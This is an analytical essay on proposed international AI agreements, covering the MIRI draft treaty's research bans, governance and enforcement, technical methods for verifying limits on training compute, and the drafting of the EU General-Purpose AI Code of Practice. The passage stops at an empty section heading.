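This is why the draft also restricts research into better methods of training general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would class each kind of work as either controlled, meaning open to monitoring, or prohibited. States would have to stop anyone on their territory from doing prohibited research, and could not help others do it through funding, teaching or publication. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

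The team estimates that the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of the key people. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring their jobs, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. It also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

A US court might strike down the research ban. The ban's main precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question. If a court did strike down the ban, the United States would still be obliged to the other parties to impose it, since a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaching an international agreement.

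### Who could change the numbers

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it could decide only by consensus. Either country could also veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the registers and propose new thresholds. Other governments could join the council's discussions when invited.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In this version, the council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. This would be fairer to other countries, but either of the two leading AI powers could be outvoted on decisions about its own industry. Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council partly because a smaller group of governments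 can change the rules faster.

The draft would allow rules to change quickly. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's director-general could change a threshold, the registration limit or the boundaries of restricted research at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it. The council could also amend the articles by consensus, and the amendment would bind every party without ratification. The commentary describes such changes as needing "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires the support of only two. In 1982 the United States objected that three quarters of the parties could change the seabed mining rules for the rest. Under this draft the United States would have a veto, but countries such as India and France would have grounds for a similar objection.

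The Montreal Protocol has a procedure that gives other states more say. Under article 2, its parties can adjust the cuts that apply to chemicals already on its lists. They receive any proposal at least six months before the meeting. If the meeting cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds all parties without new ratification, including those who voted against it, normally six months after the UN notifies them. The 1987 text only required parties to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Through adjustments, the parties agreed to end that use in industrial countries by 2000, then moved the deadline forward to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals still takes an amendment, which states must ratify.

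The same division would suit an AI agreement. Lowering a limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> would be an adjustment, and restricting a new field of research would be an amendment. Montreal's timetable alone would be too slow, because its two six-month periods add up to a year, and the computation needed for a given ability might fall by two thirds in that time. A text could let the director-general tighten a limit immediately and ask all the parties to confirm or reverse the change within the year. The separate majorities could be of states with a large share of the world's computing power and of all other states.

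The draft has no clause on signature, ratification or entry into force, although its deadlines run from the day it takes effect. Negotiators would have to decide whether two ratifications are enough or whether the Netherlands, South Korea and other countries in the chip supply chain must join first. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The team suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

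### Violations and withdrawal

A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, demand that the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. It could also send inspectors to a suspected site, and the state would have to admit them within 24 hours.

These powers would work well against a small country but badly against the United States or China. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft agreement requires consensus to hold one, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. To check on the other, each would have to rely on the inspectors already inside the other's registered sites and on its own intelligence services, which the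 draft forbids the other side to obstruct.

As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls protective actions, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. In an emergency, it could act without first trying sanctions or going to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons, keep the action proportionate and stop once the threat was over. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, but a council member that had taken the action could veto the verdict.

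The team argues that states would act this way whatever a treaty said, and that clear rules make deterrence stronger and abuse less likely. The first claim has some support, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 without any such clause. But the draft bases the right to strike on self-defence under article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of a state that never joined it. Finally, a nuclear power is unlikely to sign a first agreement that permits another to bomb its data centres.

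A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for this requirement, and they admit that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government angry enough to leave would have little reason to surrender its chips first. The team mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's clusters, but does not include them in the agreement.

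### Narrower proposals

Other proposals ask less of governments. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) also proposes a ban on systems above an agreed amount of computation, but it leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Governments could sign it more easily, but they could also ignore it more easily until those negotiations succeed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a threshold that triggers audits instead of a ban. A network of national AI safety institutes would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. Governments would find this much easier to accept because development could continue by default. However, it relies on auditors recognising a dangerous model in time,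 which the MIRI team doubts anyone can do.

In November 2026 the law and security journal Just Security published a two-part proposal that starts from the interests of states. In the first part, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, and each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, a treaty mainly needs to give each side proof that the other is holding back. But it must punish cheating if each would gain by cheating while the other kept its word, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The MIRI team also regards the race as one that both sides lose, which makes its articles on inspection easier to defend than its article on military force. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly propose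 constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit.

### The costs, and what a first text could leave out

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might leak secrets through inspections, and would hurt the industry and financial markets. It would also create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that superintelligence would carry a worse risk of abuse, because ten people or fewer might control it.

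The longer the halt lasts, the more benefit the world would lose, and the articles set no end date. In the accompanying report, the team suggests conditions for lifting the halt, including years of proven success in alignment research and a development project under global monitoring, but the draft contains none of them. It provides for a review conference every three years, but the halt would continue until Washington and Beijing both agreed to relax it. The team argues that a fixed date might arrive too early because nobody knows how long alignment will take, though it concedes that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. One compromise would be to follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ran for 25 years before its parties decided to extend it indefinitely. An AI agreement could set a shorter term and put the tests for ending or renewing the halt in an annex.

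The draft would probably still be a bad bargain for a government that puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand, and better drafting cannot settle disagreement over the size of that risk.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement sets out a gradual path towards its fifteen articles. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials, notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods before negotiating binding limits. The measures they agreed in September 2026 are closer to the start of this path than to the full draft. They include no verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

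A first agreement could reasonably contain the definitions, the chip register, notice of large training runs and a quick procedure for changing the numerical thresholds. Limits on research and provisions on military force could wait for a later agreement. The team's best argument against waiting is that chips keep spreading and algorithms keep improving. The team also warns that once models can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training will not be enough, and inspectors will have to check how existing models are being used. In August 2025 it judged that models had not clearly reached that point. Models have improved a great deal since then, so negotiators would have to reassess this before copying the articles.

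The draft would place much of the burden on companies. They would disclose their code and data to an authority that must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, which would give a French or Indian developer little protection. They could ask the technical body what counts as restricted research, but they would have no advisory role in the negotiations or on the council. Their exclusion is defensible because developers have an obvious interest in weakening the limits. Chemical companies could help write the chemical weapons treaty because it left their main business alone, whereas this draft would end the business of training ever larger models. But developers know best how an inspector could check a training run without taking their methods, and the two governments could hardly test such checks without access to the developers' data centres.

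## Checking compliance inside data centres and companies: the verification proposals of 2025 and 2026

The MIRI draft would send inspectors into data centres, but it leaves a technical body to work out how they would tell a banned training run from ordinary use of a model. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that only a small group of engineers is working on the technology needed for this. So far the field has detailed plans and some laboratory results, but no system that one government could install in another's data centres and rely on.

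### What there is to check, and who would check it

An agreement could set rules for five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Subject | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Where are they, and who owns them? | Factory records, serial numbers, spot checks |
| Data centres | Has anyone hidden one? | Satellite images, power use, sales records, informants |
| Training runs | Did the company train what it declared, and nothing else? | Sealed records, recomputed samples, power readings |
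| Deployed models | Is the model in use the one that passed the tests? | Records of what goes in and comes out, repeated tests |
| Research | Is anyone developing banned methods? | Interviews, code reviews, auditors, whistleblowers |

The inspectors could work for a rival government or for an international body. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states. Companies would probably trust an international body more with their secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would have no intelligence service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, suggests a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of other countries to carry out interviews.

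That paper probably contains the most detailed plan so far. It draws on a literature review and 18 interviews with specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. The team asked them to point out errors or answer narrow technical questions. Their answers help show whether the plan is plausible, but they do not measure how well any of it works. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed when it appeared.

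The plan covers only computing on a large scale, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. For such work, inspectors would need to confirm four claims:

1. The company did what it declared.
2. What it declared obeys the rules.
3. It did nothing else on a large scale in the data centres that inspectors know about.
4. Nobody has a large data centre that inspectors do not know about.

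A well-informed cheat will lie about the claim that inspectors are least able to check. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a false statement on three of these claims and a 20 per cent chance on the fourth, the cheat will lie about the fourth and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

Confirming compliance takes more than good inspection, because inspectors might identify a model with certainty and still be unable to say whether it is dangerous. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to know whether test results applied much beyond the settings researchers had tested. A limit on the size of a training run, like the one in the MIRI draft, avoids this problem.

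### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is a set of related methods that could support all four claims if it were fully built.

The most revealing layer of verification is inside the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets it run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Together, these features could produce signed certificates of the code and data that went into a model. Companies would need chips with both features and would have to accept system software that keeps the records. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but the industry's security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware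 flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors would also have to trust chips that a rival may have designed or made.

Network taps avoid some of this because they are separate devices. They record a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should produce. Companies would have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic and let engineers fit the devices. Manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment that connects the chips for taps to monitor all the traffic, but simpler taps that monitor less of it could go into existing data centres.

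A further layer uses sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors use these readings to estimate how much computing the chips did and check whether the declared work accounts for it. They also recompute samples of the declared work on computers they trust. The sensors can be simple. One for each rack of servers might be enough for a rough estimate, but a precise estimate could require one on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Companies would have to keep detailed records and explain any large gap between the power they used and the work they declared.

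The other three layers depend on people. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in person. In interviews, inspectors would ask narrow questions and look for inconsistent answers. National intelligence services would also look for violations, with or without the company's help. These methods are cheap and could start soonest, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. Their reliability depends heavily on how many people know what is going on. The published credits for GPT-4 name 287 contributors, excluding staff at Microsoft, and those for Google's Gemini name 1,254. These numbers may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

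Combining layers makes cheating harder because they fail in different ways. Anyone trying to defeat the devices, for example, would need help from engineers, who might reveal it. If three layers were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but this seems overstated. Both kinds of separate device need the same sort of trusted computers to analyse their data, and a government that can frighten one employee into silence can probably frighten the others. Six layers would still be safer than one, but multiplying the probabilities would overstate the chance of catching a violation.

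### What exists now, and what the 2026 tests found

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) surveys verification methods and separates those that need new technology from those that mainly need access. Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since several small sites may be able to train a model together.

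Most of the technical methods in the survey need years of research. One of the most promising is a limit on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to and from users but not the far larger flow of numbers that chips exchange when they train a model together. The limit would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would never have to see the company's code.

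According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. This is probably the closest thing to a field trial, although it involved a willing company and an allied government.

Laboratory work in 2026 concentrated on telling training from other work by its electrical signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned what permitted work looked like (answering requests and sitting idle) and flagged anything different, without having seen examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that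 Kimpson had tried to disguise in five ways. When the program ran continuously, it caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These are good results for a very small test. The model had 168 million weights, whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. But that rate comes from a single false alarm, which is too little evidence to make it reliable. Inspectors could also wait until many chips raised the alarm together, as should happen in a large training run.

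Kimpson's method also needs an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the alarm sounds almost constantly, so the problem is obvious. If the operator tampers with the recording, the program can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Earlier in the year, Gargiulo and Kulp and, separately, Rahman and Tajdari tested the opposite approach, using examples of training to teach programs to recognise it. Kimpson reports that these programs reached accuracies of 97 and 98 per cent, but that detection fell as low as 43 per cent against one disguise that the program had not learned. None of this work yet shows how well the methods would perform against a government with months to prepare.

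### One check from start to finish

Suppose an agreement requires companies to declare every large training run, and a company declares one that will use 10,000 H100 chips for 100 days. The illustrative check below combines parts of several designs.

1. The company tells its national authority how many chips it will use, for how long and for what purpose. It keeps the code, the training data and the model weights.
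2. During the run, the company saves the state of the model 10,000 times, which divides the run into 10,000 segments. For each segment it keeps a record of the starting state, the data, the code and the result. A program turns each record into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and sends only the hash to the inspectors. They cannot reconstruct the record from the hash, but if the company later changes the record, the two no longer match.
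3. When the run is over, the inspectors pick 300 segments at random.
4. The company brings those 300 records to a secure facility. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they can trust the calculations. The company guards the doors and cables, so it can make sure that nothing leaves except the agreed result.
5. The computers compare each record with its hash, repeat the training in that segment and see whether they get the same result. They also run the tests that the agreement calls for, such as counting operations or testing the finished model for dangerous abilities.
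6. The facility reports a pass or a fail, or lists the segments that the company must explain.

| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The kind of test, and everything that leaves the facility | Which segments the inspectors will pick, until the run is over |
| Inspectors | The size and dates of the run, the hashes and the result | The code, data and weights |
| Company's own government | The declaration and the result | Trade secrets, unless its own law requires them |
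| Other governments | Whether the run passed | How the model works |

The company will want proof that the inspectors receive only hashes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to provide it. An optical splitter copies the light signal that carries the hashes, so the company can read everything the inspectors receive, and neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They designed the gateway for data centres that serve customers, to keep the results of hidden work from leaving through the cables. It would not directly stop the work.

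If a share *p* of the segments is false and the inspectors check *n* of them, they find at least one false segment with a probability of about

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Running 300 checks repeats only 3 per cent of the computing and gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a company that falsified 1 per cent of its segments. If the company falsified only 0.1 per cent, the chance drops to 26 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about 3,200 checks would raise it to 96 per cent, however many records there are.

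If the company divided the run into a million shorter segments, those 3,200 checks would repeat only about 0.3 per cent of it, but the company would have to save the model a million times. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). At that size, 10,000 saved states would take up 10 petabytes, and a million would take up 1,000 petabytes.

Recomputing a result may also not reproduce it exactly, because chips round their numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts a recomputed result that is close enough to the original. This tolerance leaves a little room for dishonesty, so inspectors would prefer an exact match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that finished models, except some stored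 in a compressed format, gave outputs identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests handled together stayed the same. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicted the results of four types of Nvidia chip without using any of them. This could help inspectors who do not trust the company's hardware, but one of the specialists Baker and colleagues interviewed put the computing overhead of imitating AI chips at around 10,000 times. Cankaya's experiments did not cover training, which the example here would require.

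A pass shows that the declared run took place, but inspectors still need the power readings to judge whether the chips did anything else. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days. If the inspectors' estimate of this total could be wrong by 10 per cent, a run of 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could be hidden. That is more than three times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, but less than 4 per cent of a limit set at 10<sup>26</sup>. The same sensors could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a high limit but not a low one.

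### When a company breaks the rules

Under most arms control treaties, inspectors check weapons that belong to the governments that signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private factories, but their owners had little to gain from making nerve gas. An AI company may have much to gain from training a forbidden model, and its government may not know that it is doing so.

Licensing is the usual proposal for checking that companies comply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require companies to get an authority's approval before a training run, two would license developers, and two would make firms that rent out computing power check who their customers are. A government with such a system can stop a company early and can show other countries that it tried to enforce the agreement. But an authority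 sees only the companies that apply, and a small regulator may not understand what it approves.

When inspectors find a breach, someone has to decide whether to blame the company or the state. Baker and colleagues suggest judging this by who reported it. A government should normally discover a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so a prompt report counts in its favour and failing to report counts against it. This is consistent with states' duty to prevent violations in other areas of international law. The test is rough, though, because an honest government with a weak regulator will look guilty, and a dishonest one can report the company as soon as it expects inspectors to find the violation.

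Some governments will know about a breach and protect the company because it is important to the economy or works for the army. Licensing does not help in that case, and other countries would depend on insiders to report the breach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American programme for financial whistleblowers, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests extending the MIRI draft's offer of asylum for whistleblowers to their families. But a state can limit a secret project to a few people it has vetted and watches closely, and a reward is of little use to someone who cannot leave the country.

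Outside inspectors could instead work at the company full time. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They can notice changes that a team on a short visit would miss. But those inspectors work for the same country as the plant, whereas an AI company might have to host an official from a rival country, who would learn more every week and could not be made to forget it. Managed access works best for short visits with a narrow question. Baker and colleagues consider using AI systems as auditors because engineers can erase an AI system's memory, but they are unsure when such systems will be reliable enough. Each side would also worry about who had built the auditor.

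A company can also move its work to a country with weaker rules. Proposals to prevent this focus on advanced AI chips, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that members could track nearly every new chip from the factory onwards. Existing chips are harder to trace. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the 4.5 million it could not match, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands.

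*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. This method does not show what the chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions the Financial Action Task Force as a possible model for dealing with countries that host data centres without signing a treaty. Its members agree on common rules against money laundering and review how well each member applies them. Peer review has persuaded many governments to tighten their banking laws, but it works slowly and would be unlikely to catch an individual training run.

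The hardest difference to overcome is that software leaves few traces. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for predicting whether an AI system will do harm. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors could never be sure that a company had deleted every copy, so Barnett wants agreements to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

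Training may become hard to detect. Satellites may miss data centres that use less than about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models come to need less computing, finding hidden data centres will become impossible before the other parts of verification do. Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check limits on research, from reviewing code to sting operations. Several would involve watching scientists closely as they work, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable.

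### Responding to a suspected breach

Most alarms would probably be false, even with good instruments. A monitoring system might catch 99 per cent of cheats and wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest sites each quarter. If one of 200 data centres were cheating, the system would flag about three sites a quarter on average, and two of them would be innocent. A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish honest companies more often than dishonest ones.

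Baker and colleagues therefore propose a series of steps that become stricter as suspicion grows. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then conduct a focused investigation, and then demand closer monitoring of the site. If doubts remained, they could ask the company to pause the chips temporarily, or governments could impose a partial penalty. Proof of a serious violation could lead to sanctions, export controls or the loss of benefits under the agreement, or other parties could stop complying.

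The steps should probably treat a breach by a company separately from a breach by a state. A government that finds a breach and punishes the company has done what it promised, and other countries have little reason to punish that government as well. If the government refuses to investigate, the dispute becomes one between states.

Graded responses work badly against a company that is moving quickly. A 100-day training run could finish while lawyers were still arguing about access, and inspectors could not undo the result. Pausing the chips early would prevent this, but it would be expensive for a company that turned out to be innocent. An agreement could promise to cover some of that cost if the pause was a mistake. None of this would force a great power to let inspectors in. Other parties would have to treat a refusal as evidence against it and decide what they were willing to do.

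### Whether verification has to come before agreement

Researchers disagree about how much verification has to work before governments sign an agreement. Baker and colleagues think even states that fear the same danger might cooperate only if they can check on each other. A reply by US Vice-President J. D. Vance, quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, offers some support for this view. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might carry on.

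Others think that governments could start sooner if they accepted more intrusive methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice. This would be expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David is a blogger who admits to not being an expert and to having used AI heavily, but Barnett, and Koopmanschap and Barten, also describe switching chips off as a last resort when monitoring fails. An inspector can easily confirm that a machine has no power. Better tools would let the machines run again, which would make an agreement much cheaper to keep.

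Arms control has often begun with what each side could already check. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, the United States and the Soviet Union were divided over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow would accept about three. That summer they left underground tests out and banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. The arms limits of 1972 relied on satellites, and on-site inspections of missile bases followed only in the treaty of 1987. Verification did grow with agreement, but because the 1963 ban left out underground tests, both sides continued them for decades.

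Waiting is risky because verification may become harder with time. Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread and algorithms improve. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The MIRI team used the low end of that range. At the high end, a limit on computing power would be nearly worthless within a year. Barnett, Scher, Thiergart and the lead designer of the gateway have all worked with or for MIRI, so they have a reason to stress urgency. But even governments with much milder aims would need to know where the chips are.

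*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing the tools now by using them to enforce American export controls, which would be useful with or without a treaty. But China would then first encounter the tools as part of a policy directed against it, and might refuse them later for that reason. A joint trial would avoid this problem. Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can work together.

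The amount of verification needed before an obligation takes effect depends on the obligation. Governments can agree to report accidents or notify each other of large training runs with little more than a contact point. A chip register could begin with declarations and visits. A limit on training would require either switching off chips or using devices that both sides had tested, and a ban on certain kinds of research might never be fully verifiable. An agreement could list these obligations from the start and bring each into force once a joint technical group was satisfied that the checks worked. The group would need a deadline for its decision, since a government that disliked an obligation could otherwise delay it by refusing to accept the checks.

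Developing the verification tools will take deliberate effort. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one type of secure processor, which engineers could attach to existing chips, would take less than two years to design and test. In December 2026 the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. Research on that family of devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 137 H100 chips.

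## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: companies comment, independent chairs write

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how developers should manage the risks of their own models. This was an easier task than setting a training limit that rivals can verify. The code covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and about a thousand participants sent them criticism. Developers could comment on every draft but could not veto any of the text, and signing was voluntary.

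The code fills in the details of a law the EU had already passed. It is not an international agreement, and much of its force comes from that law.

### A voluntary text under a binding law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Every provider (a company that puts such a model on the EU market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is normally in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, can add models below this threshold.

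The four extra duties are broadly worded. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, legislators left the details to a code because the technology was so new. For example, the Act requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", while the code gives them two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after most other harm.

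Article 56 of the Act required the AI Office to help providers and others draw up the code. Providers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, at least until formal European standards are ready, while those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. The article also let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, so a company that stalled the drafting risked having less say in the rules.

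### Three drafts in four months

The European AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 through its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which was open to model providers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society and academics. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September. They divided into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Governments of EU member states followed the work through their own board, and public bodies from outside the EU attended as observers.

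The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists expertise, independence, geography and gender balance among the selection criteria. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Participants commented at meetings or in writing, and the chairs decided what to change. The chairs had about as much freedom as the chair of the chemical weapons talks had over his final text, but they used it from the first draft and did not need the participants' consent at the end.

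Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before anyone outside the process saw a draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that providers had separate workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them. Discussion followed Chatham House rules, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised all the other participants high-level minutes.

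| Text | Published | Comments due | Risks that providers of the most advanced models had to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | As before, without automated AI research |
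| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation; discrimination became optional |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | The same four, plus a duty to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights |

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs had three weeks to turn the comments into a second. The chairs admitted in the second draft's opening statement that, with so little time, they had concentrated on clarifying the text, adding missing details and making the duties proportionate. The pace was hard on everyone, but a company with a policy department in Brussels could keep up more easily than a writers' association.

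The last stage was slower. The code was due in early May 2025 but came out late, more than three months after comments on the third draft closed. The Commission published no fourth draft during those months, and much of the later argument about access concerns that period.

### What happened to the list of risks and to outside testing

The table shows that the list of risks was shortened and then partly restored. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They complained that the code was "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The final text partly addressed their complaint by requiring providers to search for risks to fundamental rights, public health and society,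 though only the four named risks apply to every advanced model automatically.

It is harder to find out who wanted the shorter list, because remarks at the provider workshops were not for attribution. A chair can have good reasons for cutting a list, such as the lack of any reliable test for large-scale discrimination. But outsiders could not tell whether the chairs had been persuaded by an argument or had given in to pressure from lobbyists.

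The dispute over external evaluation, in which experts from outside the company test its model, is better documented. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked for enough independent testing before release but left much of the detail open. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required an outside assessment unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe. The final code keeps this requirement, with two exceptions. A provider can skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the provider must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

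Companies objected, with some justification, that this went beyond the law, since the Act requires evaluation but allows a company to do it internally. Bengio answered that companies should not "grade their own homework", CSIS reports. Both sides could claim a partial win, because the code kept outside testing but included exceptions that a determined company could use to avoid it.

In the United States, New York and California both considered requiring outside evaluation of frontier developers but dropped the idea, New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it. The EU code's independent chairs therefore resisted pressure better than two of the three state legislatures, possibly because they did not have to win a vote. They also had less at stake, since a company that disliked the rule could decline to sign.

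### Who signed, and who did not

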